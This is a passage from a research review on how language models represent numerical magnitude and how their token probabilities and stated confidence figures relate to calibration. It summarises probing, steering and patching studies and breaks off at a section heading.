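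The team also added the probe's own loss to the fine-tuning, which trains the activations to separate larger from smaller numbers more clearly. The average rose to 94.8% (last column), although Llama 3.1 did slightly worse. Yuchi and colleagues take this as evidence that better internal representations lead to better answers. They did not change the activations directly while a model was answering, so they can't say how the model uses them.

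They also warn that the probes do not generalise well. A probe trained on ordinary decimals explained only 56% of the variation in the logarithms of numbers in scientific notation, and a probe trained on scientific notation explained 34% for decimals. A probe trained on both explained more than 99%. The low error of 2.3% therefore depends on training the probe with the notations and form of question used in the test. The study used only positive powers of ten and numbers without units, so it does not cover numbers such as 10⁻³ or comparisons such as 5 miles with 50 metres.

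### A line, a logarithm or a set of digits

Researchers disagree about how models represent the size of numbers. Suppose a model represents each number as a point in space. On a linear scale, the distance between two points is the difference between the numbers, so 800 is as far from 900 as 100 is from 200. On a logarithmic scale, the distance depends on their ratio, so 10 is as far from 20 as 100 is from 200, and 800 is much closer to 900 than 100 is to 200.

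A digit code works more like a combination lock, with a separate wheel for each decimal place. Each digit from 0 to 9 sits on a circle, 36 degrees from the next, so 9 is next to 0. Going from 199 to 200 turns all three wheels, so those numbers are further apart than 100 and 200, which differ on only one wheel. The table shows the distances under each code. The last column assumes circles with a radius of 1.

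| Pair | Linear | Logarithmic (base 10) | Digit circles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 20 | 10 | 0.30 | 0.62 |
| 100 and 200 | 100 | 0.30 | 0.62 |
| 800 and 900 | 100 | 0.05 | 0.62 |
| 199 and 200 | 1 | 0.002 | 1.07 |
| 100 and 900 | 800 | 0.95 | 1.18 |

In every experiment by Zhu and colleagues, the probes predicted the logarithm of the number, although the paper's title suggests a linear scale. The experiments showed that a linear formula can read the logarithm, so the scale is logarithmic in the table's sense. Small neural networks, which can also fit curves, had no clear advantage as probes. In Llama 2 7B, the first layer's activations mainly reflected how many digits a number had. By layer 10 the probe's estimates closely followed the number's value, but at every layer fewer than half of the estimates were within 1% of it.

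*Number Representations in LLMs* (AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues, 2025) used principal component analysis to study how models space numbers. This method finds the direction in which the activations vary most, without using the numbers' values. The paper then measured the gaps between numbers near successive powers of ten. Each gap would be ten times the one before on a linear scale, and equal to it on a logarithmic scale. In six models the ratio of successive gaps was between 0.54 and 1.33, which is much closer to logarithmic. But in one of them, Llama 3.1 8B, the numbers were only loosely in order.

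The method also affects the result. When AlQuabeh and colleagues searched for the direction that best tracks the numbers' values, the ratios ranged from 1.15 to 14.87. As a control, they used random letter strings matched in length to the numbers, because larger numbers usually take more tokens. In Pythia 2.8B, the letter strings had almost the same order and spacing as the numbers, so for that model, at least, much of the apparent number line may reflect the length of the text.

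Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, began by examining models' errors. When Llama 3 8B added seven numbers, most of its wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10 or 100. They also had it compare numbers that differed in a single digit, such as 121 and 171. It was right 94% of the time when the units differed, 97% for the tens and 92% for the hundreds. If the model compared numbers by their overall size, it should have done best on the hundreds, where the numbers are furthest apart.

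Levy and Geva then trained probes to find each digit's position on its own circle, using numbers up to 2,000. Averaged over all but the first few layers, the probes recovered every digit of 91% of the held-out numbers in Llama 3 and 92% in Mistral 7B. Probes for the digits of the same numbers in other bases mostly recovered no more than 20%, and a single circle for the whole number worked less than 1% of the time. Llama 3 has one token for each number up to 999, so the token for 375 doesn't contain separate digits, and the model must have learned them from the way the number appears in text. Levy and Geva suggest that representing numbers by their digits protects exact values from noise. If a number were stored only as a size on a scale, a 1% error would turn 120 into 121, but a small shift on each digit's circle still leaves the digits readable.

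*Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) uses tools from psychology to try to reconcile these results. Weber's law states that the smallest difference a person can notice is proportional to the size of what they are comparing. Someone who can just tell 10 from 12 would need about 120 to tell it from 100. Cacioli measured the distances between the activations for 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000. In the later half of the layers in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, a logarithmic scale always fitted the distances better than a linear one. At the best layers in Llama, the logarithmic scale explained 83% to 88% of the variation, compared with 14% to 32% for the linear scale.

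Cacioli argues that a logarithmic curve looks straight over a short range, which lets linear probes work as well, and that the structure of the digits is real but less important. The first argument addresses a disagreement that hardly exists, because Cacioli describes Zhu and colleagues as finding that a linear target worked better than a logarithmic one, when they used only logarithms. The second argument rests on a test in which a number's size explained 55% to 63% of the variation in distance and its count of digits only 8% to 15%. But the test considered how many digits a number has, not which ones. Every number above 9 in the set also ends in 0 or 5, so the study was unlikely to reveal a separate circle for the units digit.

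The codes can also coexist, because thousands of activations leave room for a rough scale of size alongside exact digits. A helix, the shape of a spiral staircase, combines the two. The height gives the size and the angle gives the last digit, so 7, 17 and 27 line up vertically. Kumar and colleagues compared several shapes. In all 338 cases with strong evidence, the best shape was either a helix whose radius changes with the value or a torus, a ring-shaped surface that combines two circles.

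### What happens when researchers change the activations

Interventions are a better test of whether a model uses any of these codes. Zhu and colleagues gave Mistral 7B the problem 5678 + 1234 and replaced the activations at one digit with those from a problem starting with 9999. When they did this at the 7, the model answered 6932, the correct sum of 5698 and 1234. Probes at that position can read the number so far, which would have changed from 567 to 999. But the answer changed as if only the 7 had become a 9, which fits a digit code.

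In another experiment, the researchers pushed the activations in the direction that the probe associates with larger answers. The model then gave a larger number in 73% of cases, but any increase counted as a success. In one example, the answer rose from 6455 to 12515. So this direction affects the output, but pushing along it gives little control over the result.

Levy and Geva tried to make exact changes by moving one digit to the opposite side of its circle, which should turn 375 into 325. When they asked Llama 3 for the number plus zero, it gave exactly the intended number in 10% to 15% of cases and came close in about half. Moving the model's internal state along a linear scale, by an amount adjusted to produce a particular number, succeeded less than 1% of the time. The digit circles therefore affect the answer. Levy and Geva suggest that most attempts missed because the model may have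 other codes for the same number or may have passed the information on before they intervened.

Cacioli's planned intervention failed because both models already compared ordinary numerals almost perfectly, leaving little room for it to change their answers. In a later, exploratory test, the models compared expressions such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight". At layer 5 of Llama, pushing along the size direction shifted the probability of an answer by an average of 2.8 percentage points, about four times as much as a random push. At layer 23, where the logarithmic pattern was strongest, the effect was only 1.2 times that of a random push. These effects are small and come from a single-author preprint, but they suggest that a model does not necessarily rely on the clearest pattern.

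Cacioli also found logarithmic patterns for durations and distances, although the models did no better than chance at picking the larger of two durations or distances. That test mixed units, such as "1 year" and "200 days", so the models may have failed at converting units rather than at comparing sizes. Cacioli did not run the planned version with a single unit. Evidence from interventions is scarce in this field, and *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) notes that, despite the many studies of such geometry, very little work has shown that it affects what models output.

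### The next number before its first digit

To make an estimate, the model must also produce a number that is not in the prompt. If it writes one digit per token, it determines the order of magnitude only when it stops adding digits or places the decimal point. *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2026) examines whether the model's activations contain the order of magnitude before it writes the first digit.

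The researchers gave Llama 2 7B about 66,000 artificial series of numbers, such as noisy waves, and had it continue each one 100 times to estimate its distribution for the next number. They then trained small neural networks to predict this distribution from the model's activations at the last comma of the series. Each of these nonlinear probes has one part that predicts the order of magnitude and another that predicts the value within it.

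The probes got the order of magnitude right more than 90% of the time. For series between −1 and 1, the probes' average squared error in predicting the mean of the model's answers was 0.006, compared with 0.035 for using the average of the series. They also recovered the spread of the model's answers. Their 90% intervals contained 90.5% to 91.3% of the answers, and their 50% intervals contained 48.2% to 52.7%.

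On real data, such as birth and passenger statistics, the results depended on the probes' training data. When it included other series from the same datasets, the 90% intervals contained 88.5% of the model's answers. This fell to 82.1% on datasets absent from the training data and to 67.7% for probes trained only on artificial series. Piskorz and colleagues suspect that the very wide range of magnitudes caused much of the difficulty.

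These results suggest that a model has information about the size of a number before it writes the digits, but they don't show that it settles on a number first. The information has to be present in some form, because the text so far and the model's weights completely determine the distribution. The results show that a small network can extract it from a single position. Such a network might do part of the forecasting itself, for example by estimating the spread from the noise in the series, and the team did not intervene on the activations to rule this out. The intervals also describe what the model will write, which can be wrong even if its answers are consistent. On the artificial series, though, the probes predicted the true next value about as well as the average of 20 to 25 of the model's answers.

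### 9.11 and 9.9

The best-known error in comparing numbers is the claim that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. The survey *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes this to tokenization. Many models split 9.11 into "9", "." and "11", and 9.9 into "9", "." and "9", so a model that compares the last tokens ranks 9.11 higher because 11 is larger than 9.

This can't be the whole explanation. *Tool-Augmented Policy Optimization* (2025) shows Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct making the same mistake with 9.11 and 9.8, although Qwen models have a separate token for each digit. The model reasoned step by step and wrote that .11 is greater than .8 because 11 is greater than 8. It may have learned this from text about software versions, where 9.11 comes after 9.8. *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B on the plain question and on the same question after "Q:", and proposed that the error depends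 on the format of the prompt.

Reasoning can prevent the error if the model gives both numbers the same number of decimal places before comparing them. *Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization* (2025) includes an example in which a reasoning model with only 1.5 billion weights compared 8.11 with 8.9. It rewrote 8.9 as 8.90, compared 0.11 with 0.90 and answered correctly. The comparison therefore doesn't require a larger model, although one correct answer doesn't show how reliable the small model is.

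It is unclear how often current frontier models make such errors. GPT-4.1's score of 94% on mixed notation is a poor guide because GPT-4.1 is an older model that answers without reasoning first. Some recent models still get a single digit wrong on a related task, counting the items in a list. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) found that when Google's Gemma 4 26B, which answered immediately, miscounted, it was most often off by exactly ten. It was ten too low in 11 of its 49 wrong answers, and in 14 of 42 when it wrote the number in words. Gemini 3.7 Flash sometimes missed by exactly one hundred on long lists and still got the last digit right. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 made no errors of exactly 50 or 100, but its lists had at most 300 items.

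### From sizes to probabilities

None of these studies tests whether a model's knowledge of the size of numbers carries over to probabilities. Cacioli mentions probability only as a possible use of the same methods. Whole percentages are ordinary numbers between 0 and 100, so a model that orders such numbers correctly very likely also treats 70% as more than 60%. This is less certain for decimals such as 0.7, because Levy and Geva studied only whole numbers, and the comparisons by Yuchi and colleagues used only numbers that were 10 or larger.

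A logarithmic scale would also represent high probabilities poorly. It places 98 and 99 very close together and 1 and 2 far apart, yet a claim with a 98% chance of being right is twice as likely to be wrong as one with a 99% chance. A model could distinguish 98 from 99 by their last digits, but that alone would not represent the doubled risk. To judge which claims should get 70%, a model needs information about how likely each claim is to be true, not just the order of the percentages.

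## What next-token training teaches about confidence

A base model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text. When the text is a question, some continuations are answers, and the total probability of an answer can be used as a measure of confidence in it. Training with log loss pushes these probabilities towards calibration. But when the text contains a written percentage, log loss trains the model to predict the number a person chose, and that person may have been overconfident.

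### Why log loss favours calibrated answers

Suppose a base model answers trivia questions, and on some of them its most probable answer has a probability of 70%, counting every way of wording it. That answer is right on 60% of these questions. The average loss from how the model splits probability between that answer and all others is −0.6 ln 0.7 − 0.4 ln 0.3 = 0.696. If the model gave that answer 60% and raised the others in proportion, this loss would fall to −0.6 ln 0.6 − 0.4 ln 0.4 = 0.673. The model could make this improvement of 0.023 per question without learning any new facts, just by lowering its confidence whenever it is 70% sure.

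*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues at Apple, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) uses this example to explain why base models should be calibrated. It argues that training on log loss should already have made such an easy improvement.

Their theorem states the connection exactly. It uses a rule B that sorts answers by meaning, so that "Michio Sugeno" and "The winner was Prof. Sugeno" fall into the same group. For a question x, let k be the group with the most probability and c its total probability:

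c = Σ p(z | x), summed over all texts z with B(z) = k.

In practice, the model's confidence c on a question is measured by sampling many runs at temperature 1 and taking the share that give the most common answer. Let a(c) be the share of questions with confidence c for which that answer is correct. The model is calibrated if a(c) = c for every c.

Now consider an adjustment that multiplies the probability of every text in the top group by exp(τ) and then divides all probabilities by 1 − c + c exp(τ), so that they again sum to 1. The number τ lies between −1 and 1 and can differ between levels of confidence. If p′ is the adjusted model and y the correct answer, the theorem is

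a(c) = c for every c ⇔ E[−ln p(y | x)] ≤ E[−ln p′(y | x)] for every choice of τ.

In words, a model is perfectly calibrated if and only if no adjustment of this kind lowers its average log loss.

A short calculation shows why. On questions with confidence c, the adjustment changes the average loss by

ln(1 − c + c exp(τ)) − aτ.

This is zero at τ = 0, where its slope is c − a, and the curve bends upwards everywhere. If c equals a, the curve is lowest at τ = 0, so no adjustment helps. If c is greater than a, some negative τ lowers the loss. In the example, the best choice is τ = −0.44, which multiplies the favourite's 0.70 by 0.643 to give 0.45. Dividing by the new total, 0.75, gives 0.60. Nakkiran and colleagues also prove an approximate version, in which a model is close to calibrated if and only if such adjustments can lower its loss only slightly.

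### The steps without a proof

The calibration of real models depends on whether training makes these adjustments, which the theorem doesn't establish. Nakkiran and colleagues have to assume that a base model has already made any adjustment that is easy for it to learn. They cite a 2024 proof by Błasiok and colleagues of a similar claim. Roughly, if small networks can represent an adjustment, then it won't lower the loss of a somewhat larger network that already has the lowest loss possible for its size. Nobody can guarantee that a language model has reached that minimum.

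It is also hard to say which adjustments are easy. The model writes one token at a time, so it has to make all the Sugeno answers less likely before it has written the name. If g is the chance that the finished answer will fall into the top group after a given next token, the adjustment multiplies that token's probability by 1 − g + g exp(τ) and then rescales. With τ = −0.44, the factor is 0.643 for a first token that always leads to Sugeno and 1 for one that never does. If 70% of the answers that begin with "The" go on to name Sugeno, its factor is 0.75. After rescaling, "The" has the same probability as before, so the model has to make the correction later in the sentence.

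The model therefore needs a forecast of its own answer at every step, including before the first token, but it doesn't need to identify the correct answer. Nakkiran and colleagues proved that, given these forecasts, a small additional circuit can compute the adjusted probabilities. This shows that a network can represent the adjustment, but not that training will produce it. They also acknowledge that several steps of the argument still lack formal definitions and proofs.

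The argument also requires the test questions to resemble the training text. Nakkiran and colleagues expect it to fail on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, where the most likely text may well be the wrong answer. A model could also be calibrated on average but overconfident about trivia and underconfident about mathematics. To avoid this, it has to recognise the kind of question, which should be easy when the kinds differ this much.

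### Base models that answer directly

Early evidence that base models are calibrated came from multiple-choice tests, where the probability a model gives to a single letter is its confidence in that answer. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) found good calibration on such tests, and larger models were better calibrated. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) plotted GPT-4's confidence against its accuracy and found that the base model was well calibrated but clearly became less so after post-training.

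*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) reports the same pattern in six newer open models, tested on MMLU, a set of four-option questions from 57 subjects. The base versions had calibration errors between 0.04 and 0.10. The chat versions, tested in their usual chat format, had errors between 0.11 and 0.42, although all six answered more questions correctly than their base versions.

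Nakkiran and colleagues extended such tests to open-ended answers, running more than 650 evaluations of Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion weights. The questions came from two trivia sets (TriviaQA and SimpleQA) and two mathematics sets (GSM8K and OpenMathInstruct-2). Each prompt included five worked examples, and the researchers sampled 50 replies per question at temperature 1. For trivia, another language model grouped the replies that meant the same thing. The researchers took the most common answer as the model's answer, and that answer's share of the 50 replies as the model's confidence.

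When base models answered directly, in a word or a full sentence, nearly all were well calibrated, including models with fewer than a billion weights. More accurate models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. A weak model can be calibrated if its answers vary widely on questions it can't answer reliably. If its most common answer appears in 10 of 50 replies, its confidence is 20%, and calibration requires that answer to be right on only one such question in five. This applies at temperature 1, because lower temperatures inflate the frequency of the most common answer.

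Base models became underconfident on mathematics when they wrote out their reasoning before answering, a method known as chain-of-thought. For example, if 30 of 50 replies give the right answer and the other 20 contain various mistakes, the model's confidence in the right answer is 60%, but on GSM8K the most common answer was almost always right. Nakkiran and colleagues had predicted that reasoning could break calibration, because a model that needs to work out a problem usually can't predict its answer before it starts.

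They also tested this explanation directly. For each of five Qwen2.5 base models, they trained a small set of extra weights to predict the distribution of the model's own answers from the question alone. They did this for three styles of reply, which gave 15 cases, all on GSM8K. Where the prediction was good, the original model was also well calibrated. The poor predictions came from chain-of-thought replies and from the smallest model when it answered in full sentences. This pattern supports the explanation, but 15 cases from one model family and one set of questions can't rule out another cause, such as the difficulty of the task.

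Chat models were often miscalibrated in all three styles, usually through overconfidence. The cause seems to be the type of post-training. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B. The base version and a version fine-tuned on example replies were both trained with log loss, and both were better calibrated than a version that was then trained further with direct preference optimization. This method trains a model to favour the better of two replies, and its loss is not a proper scoring rule for the answers.

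Fine-tuning on examples can also harm calibration. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) reports that models became overconfident in languages with few available texts, even when the tuning data contained none of those languages and accuracy did not improve. This is compatible with the theorem, which guarantees calibration only on the kind of text the loss covers.

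### A stated percentage is a prediction about a writer

The results so far concern the probabilities a model assigns to answers. Nakkiran and colleagues didn't study the percentages a model writes in its responses, and the theorem doesn't apply to them. In the 70% favourite example, the training text contains the correct answer, so the loss penalizes overconfidence. But when the text reads "I'm 90% sure", the loss rewards predicting "90" whether or not the writer was right.

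Suppose the training text contains 100 forum posts that each answer a trivia question and add how sure the writer is.

| | Writer says 90% | Writer says 50% | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer is right | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| Answer is wrong | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Suppose 80% of the posts in a training set state 90% confidence and the rest state 50%, and the writers who say 90% are right 75% of the time. If a model has no other information about a post, it minimizes its log loss by giving "90" a probability of 0.80 and "50" a probability of 0.20. These probabilities are perfectly calibrated as predictions of the text, but the 90% itself is 15 points too high as a statement about the answers. Writing 75% instead would lower the expected Brier score by 0.15² = 0.0225, but "75" never appears in these posts, so giving it any probability raises the log loss.

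Now suppose the model can also distinguish right answers from wrong ones. It should give "90" a probability of 60/70, or 86%, after a right answer and 20/30, or 67%, after a wrong one. The percentages it states would average 84% for right answers and 77% for wrong ones. Imitation can therefore make a stated percentage somewhat informative, but only to the extent that the writers were more confident when they were right. At a temperature near zero, this difference disappears from the output because "90" is the most likely numeral in both cases.

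*Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (Vandeventer, Imrem and Wild, 2026) makes the general version of this argument. It argues that a model picks up people's ways of expressing confidence but not their accuracy, so calibration has to come from outside, for example from adjustments based on held-out data. All three authors belong to a company that develops an alternative kind of model, so they have a commercial interest in this conclusion. Their argument fits the forum posts but not the answer probabilities of base models, which were calibrated without outside help.

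### Round numbers and common numerals

The forum posts contain only two figures, but real writers also favour certain numbers. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) reviews research on how people state probabilities. People treat multiples of 5 as round numbers and may say 50 when they mean 47. They also use round numbers to show that they don't know the exact value, and an unnecessarily precise figure can seem pedantic.

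Rounding does little harm in the middle of the scale. Rounding to the nearest 10% moves a figure by at most 5 points, which adds at most 0.05² = 0.0025 to the expected Brier score, a ninth of the increase from saying 90% instead of 75%. Rounding matters more at the ends of the scale, where going from 99.5% to 100% drops a 1 in 200 risk from the estimate.

A preference for particular numerals could distort estimates more. Ulmer and colleagues counted percentages in several kinds of text and found that 100 was extremely common in newspaper articles, often in quotations from people expressing complete certainty. The number 50 was much more common in books and Reddit comments than in scientific papers. A model trained on such text may give these numerals extra probability regardless of the claim being assessed.

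The evidence is mixed on whether models most often use the expressions of confidence that are most common in their training text. Ulmer and colleagues compared how often different percentages appear in a collection of texts with how often six commercial models used them. The rank correlation, which is 0 for unrelated rankings and 1 for identical ones, ranged from 0.06 to 0.47. For words and phrases that express certainty or doubt, it ranged from 0.33 to 0.53. The researchers could not check whether the models had trained on the texts they counted.

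Models also use only a few of the available confidence values. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* cites findings that, without calibration training, stated confidence clusters at a few points on the scale and separates right from wrong answers less well than token probabilities do. A bias toward round percentages can't fully explain the clustering. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Qwen3-32B rated its confidence from 0 to 9, a scale without round numbers, and its ratings still clustered on a few values.

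The social situation in the prompt also affects how models express confidence, as it does for people. Ulmer and colleagues gave the six models the same 250 trivia questions in different roles, such as an employee trying to impress a boss or a suspect answering an interrogator. When a citizen addressed a monarch, the models almost always expressed some uncertainty, often in both words and numbers. In the neutral version, most used only one of the two or neither. The calibration of their figures also changed drastically between roles. A prediction of what a person would say should vary with the person's role, even though a calibrated estimate shouldn't depend on who is listening.

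### What "likely" means in percentages

Words such as "likely" are a more direct test of what models have learned from human usage, because researchers have measured what people mean by them. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, what probability from 0 to 100 each of 11 such expressions conveys. They asked each model about each expression ten times and compared the answers with averages that Mosteller and Youtz had compiled from 20 studies of people.

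Averaged over all models, the values for the expressions were in the same order as people's, and most were close. The largest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51 for models and 37 for people. The average for people combines answers from some who take "possible" to mean a chance near zero and others who take it to mean a chance near 50%. The models also disagreed more about "possible" than about any other expression.

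Opposites offer another comparison. If "likely" means 80%, "unlikely" should mean 20%, so the two should add up to 100.

| Pair | Sum for people | Sum for models |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible and certain | 98 | 99.9 |
| Very unlikely and very likely | 93 | 95.7 |
| Improbable and probable | 84 | 91.3 |
| Unlikely and likely | 85 | 95.7 |

The models' sums were closer to 100 than people's on every pair, mainly because the models gave higher values to words such as "unlikely" and "improbable". A perfect imitator would have reproduced the human sums. But the prompt defined 50 as a coin flip, which may have made the models' answers more symmetrical and pulled "possible" towards the middle. The models were also all assistants, so the results may partly reflect post-training.

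Petridis and colleagues then had each model turn a random number into a phrase and, in a separate query, turn the phrase back into a number. The frontier models were consistent in both directions, but a few models did no better than chance.

Models seem to confuse what "likely" means with which claims are likely. Petridis and colleagues cite a study by Belem and colleagues in which models translated a speaker's words into a percentage. Models gave the same word a higher percentage when the speaker's claim was true according to the model than when it was false. This was an error, because the task was to report the speaker's confidence. People made it too, but the effect was much larger in models. The error also shows that a model's information about a claim can influence the percentage it writes.

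Words may convey uncertainty better than numerals. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) tested a model in situations where it should have been uncertain. The model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of cases when it answered in words, and in 80% when it used a numerical scale on which 5 meant certain. It put most of the probability on the token "5", so chance in sampling doesn't explain the error. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026) added phrases to statements and measured how calibrated the models' probabilities for those statements were. Adding "possibly" improved calibration more consistently than adding "I'm 0% confident", which had smaller effects.

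### Why a stated percentage would be calibrated at all

In a comment on *Are language models good at making predictions?* (2023), a blog post about GPT-4's forecasts, Tao Lin wrote that base models are sometimes perfectly calibrated and chat models are not. The post's author, dynomight, asked whether log loss explained this, since a model that predicts tokens well might also state good percentages.

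Another reader, Sune, objected. If someone describes a situation as the beginning of a story and samples many continuations, the share in which an event happens should be calibrated, as long as the training text doesn't favour certain endings. But a model asked for a forecast writes a numeral, and log loss makes that numeral calibrated only if the predictions in the training text were calibrated, which Sune thought very unlikely. justinpombrio agreed and added that people are probably badly calibrated, so a model that mimics them should be too.

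Part of the puzzle comes from conflating the probabilities a model assigns to answer tokens with the percentages it writes. The GPT-4 plots, like most of the good results for base models, used token probabilities. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured both in the same base models. For each MMLU question, they presented the four options one at a time and asked for a percentage confidence that the option was correct. They also asked whether the option was correct and recorded the probability of the token "true", a method that Kadavath and colleagues introduced. The table shows the results for base models only.

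| Base model | Calibration error, answer letter | Calibration error, "true" token | Calibration error, stated percentage | Brier score, stated percentage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.52 | 0.45 |

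The stated percentages were much worse than the letter probabilities in every model. Since one option in four is correct, a model that always wrote 25% would have a calibration error of zero and a Brier score of 0.19. Only Llama 3.1 70B had a better Brier score than that. If Gemma 3 27B erred only by overstating, its stated percentages averaged about 77%, though only 25% of the options were correct. Instruction tuning made all six models' stated percentages even less calibrated.

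At least on this test, Sune's doubt was justified: the percentages that base models stated were mostly not calibrated. The test is hard for them because they have seldom seen text in which someone rates each option of a quiz in turn. The high Brier scores also come largely from inflated figures, so the figures may still rank the options correctly. A low calibration error isn't always a good sign. The probability that Gemma 3 4B gave to "true" had a calibration error of only 0.02, but its Brier score was 0.19, no better than giving 25% every time.

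The percentages from Llama 3.1 70B clearly carried information, which still needs an explanation. Some writers in the training text, such as forecasters who track their accuracy, may be well calibrated, and the model may imitate them when the prompt resembles their work. Prompts can shift a model towards more or less reliable text. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-3 answered 63% of trivia questions correctly when given the question alone, 42% when the prompt added "I'm certain it's...", 56% with "I would need to double check but maybe it's..." and 66% with "Online says it's...". They also found, in a large collection of training text, that expressions of uncertainty on question-and-answer sites tend to appear in the answers, and expressions of certainty in the questions.

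This shows that models pick up on the kind of text they are continuing, but it doesn't show that the training text contains many calibrated percentages. Zhou et al. and Ulmer et al. counted how often numerals occur but didn't measure how often the claims attached to them were true.

Alternatively, the model may infer the figure from the claim itself, as in the forum posts. The study by Belem and colleagues suggests that models do use what they have learned about a claim this way.

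Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, looked for the source of stated confidence in the training data. They used models whose training data is public, mainly from the OLMo family. For each trivia question, they retrieved ten training texts that shared words with the question and answer, and ten that shared words with the request for a probability and the model's reply. They then computed a gradient, the direction in which training would change the model's weights, for each text and for the model's exchange about the question. The more similar the two gradients, the greater the text's estimated influence.

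In OLMo2-7B, the texts about the subject had more influence than generic texts about confidence in about 59% of comparisons. In the larger OLMo2-13B, they had more influence in only 44%. Xia and colleagues conclude that OLMo2-13B may imitate expressions of certainty instead of relying on the content. The texts about the subject generally had more influence on questions that the models answered correctly.

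These percentages are close to an even split, and the method doesn't show why a model writes 0.9 and not 0.6. When Xia and colleagues left the stated figure out of the calculation, the results hardly changed. They take this as a sign that the method is robust, but it also means the influence scores mostly reflect the question, the answer and the wording of the request. The models had also been through post-training. The study therefore gives some support to both imitation and inference from content, but doesn't show how much each contributes to a particular number.

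The remaining explanation is later training, which may be the most important one for chat models because developers can train a model on whether its answers were right. *ConfTuner*, for example, uses a score that is best when the model writes the figure closest to its true chance of being correct. Text written by people rarely contains this kind of feedback. In experiments by Lin and colleagues, GPT-3 got it from labelled examples.

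## How a model produces a stated confidence

Training data can suggest where a model might have picked up the figure 70, but it can't show why the model writes 70 after one answer and 95 after another. To find out, researchers trace the signal through the model's activations from the answer to the figure, testing two pairs of hypotheses.

A model may compute its confidence only when asked, from the question and the answer it gave. Or it may assess every answer as it finishes writing it, store the result, and retrieve that result if asked.

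The other two possibilities concern what the stated confidence is based on. It may be based on token probabilities, so that a model reports high confidence in "Sugeno" because it gave those tokens a high probability. Or the model may evaluate the finished answer separately, in which case it could report low confidence in an answer whose tokens had a high probability.

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026), Kumaran, Conmy and four colleagues at Google DeepMind tested both pairs, mainly on Google's open model Gemma 3 27B. They showed the model a trivia question and its earlier answer, and asked it to pick one of ten confidence classes, from "No chance" (0–10%) to "Almost certain" (90–100%), without any reasoning. On 7,858 questions, the calibration error was 0.12. The AUROC was 0.71, so the ratings carried some information about which answers were right.

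The experiments centre on two tokens in this prompt, the line break directly after the answer and the colon at the end, after which the model writes its rating. Activations at any token depend only on the text up to that token, and the request for a rating comes after the line break. If there is a confidence signal at the line break, the model computed it before receiving the request.

### From the answer to the figure

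In steering, researchers add a chosen pattern to the activations at one token and one layer, and see whether the output changes. To get the pattern, Kumaran and colleagues averaged the activations from 25 "Almost certain" trials and subtracted the average for 25 "No chance" trials. The answers in all 50 trials were correct, so the pattern doesn't simply separate right answers from wrong ones. Adding it at the line break raised the confidence ratings, and subtracting it lowered them. If the model computed its confidence only on request, steering there should have had little effect. In the 62-layer model, steering worked best at layers 21 to 25 for the line break and layers 30 to 35 for the final colon. It had no effect at the token after the line break, or at the colon just before the answer, where the model chooses the answer's first token.

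Patching tests whether the line break can change the rating by itself. The researchers replaced the answer's tokens with an uninformative average, which pushed the ratings down to the lowest class. Restoring the original activations at only the line break, at layer 25, brought back 24% of the lost confidence, while restoring them at only the next token brought back none. The line break therefore affects the rating and doesn't just reflect a signal that acts elsewhere. In the reverse test, called noising, they left the answer intact and replaced the activations at the line break with an average. This disrupted some of the ratings, so the model normally uses those activations.

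The line break might still hold only a copy of the answer, which the model assesses later. To rule this out, the team swapped line-break activations between trials. Moving them from a low-confidence trial into a high-confidence one lowered the rating, although the question and answer in the prompt stayed the same. The opposite swap raised it. Because activations from any other trial can disturb the model, the team also swapped them between trials with similar confidence as a control. Swaps between high- and low-confidence trials shifted the rating more than these control swaps did.

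The last method blocks attention, the mechanism by which the model passes information from earlier tokens to later ones. For this test, the researchers used a very short prompt to ask the model for a figure from 0 to 9. When they blocked the final colon from attending to the question and answer, about 10% of the figures changed, no more than when they blocked it from attending to an irrelevant token. This rules out the possibility that the model assesses the answer afresh at the final colon. Blocking the colon from attending to the line break changed up to 21% of the figures, with the largest effect at layers 30 to 36. Blocking the line break from attending to the answer changed about 20%, at layers 22 to 28. The signal therefore passes from the answer to the line break and, several layers later, from the line break to the colon.

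But there are other routes. In the original prompt, with more than a hundred tokens of instructions between the line break and the colon, cutting the direct link between them had no effect. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the instructions relay the signal. When they stopped all later tokens from reading the answer, 70% of the ratings changed. Letting only the line break read it reduced this to 40%. Some of the tokens after the request must therefore be reading the answer directly, and they may be doing some of the assessment at that point. Kumaran and colleagues describe storage and retrieval as the dominant mechanism, not the only one.

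### How little the token probabilities explain

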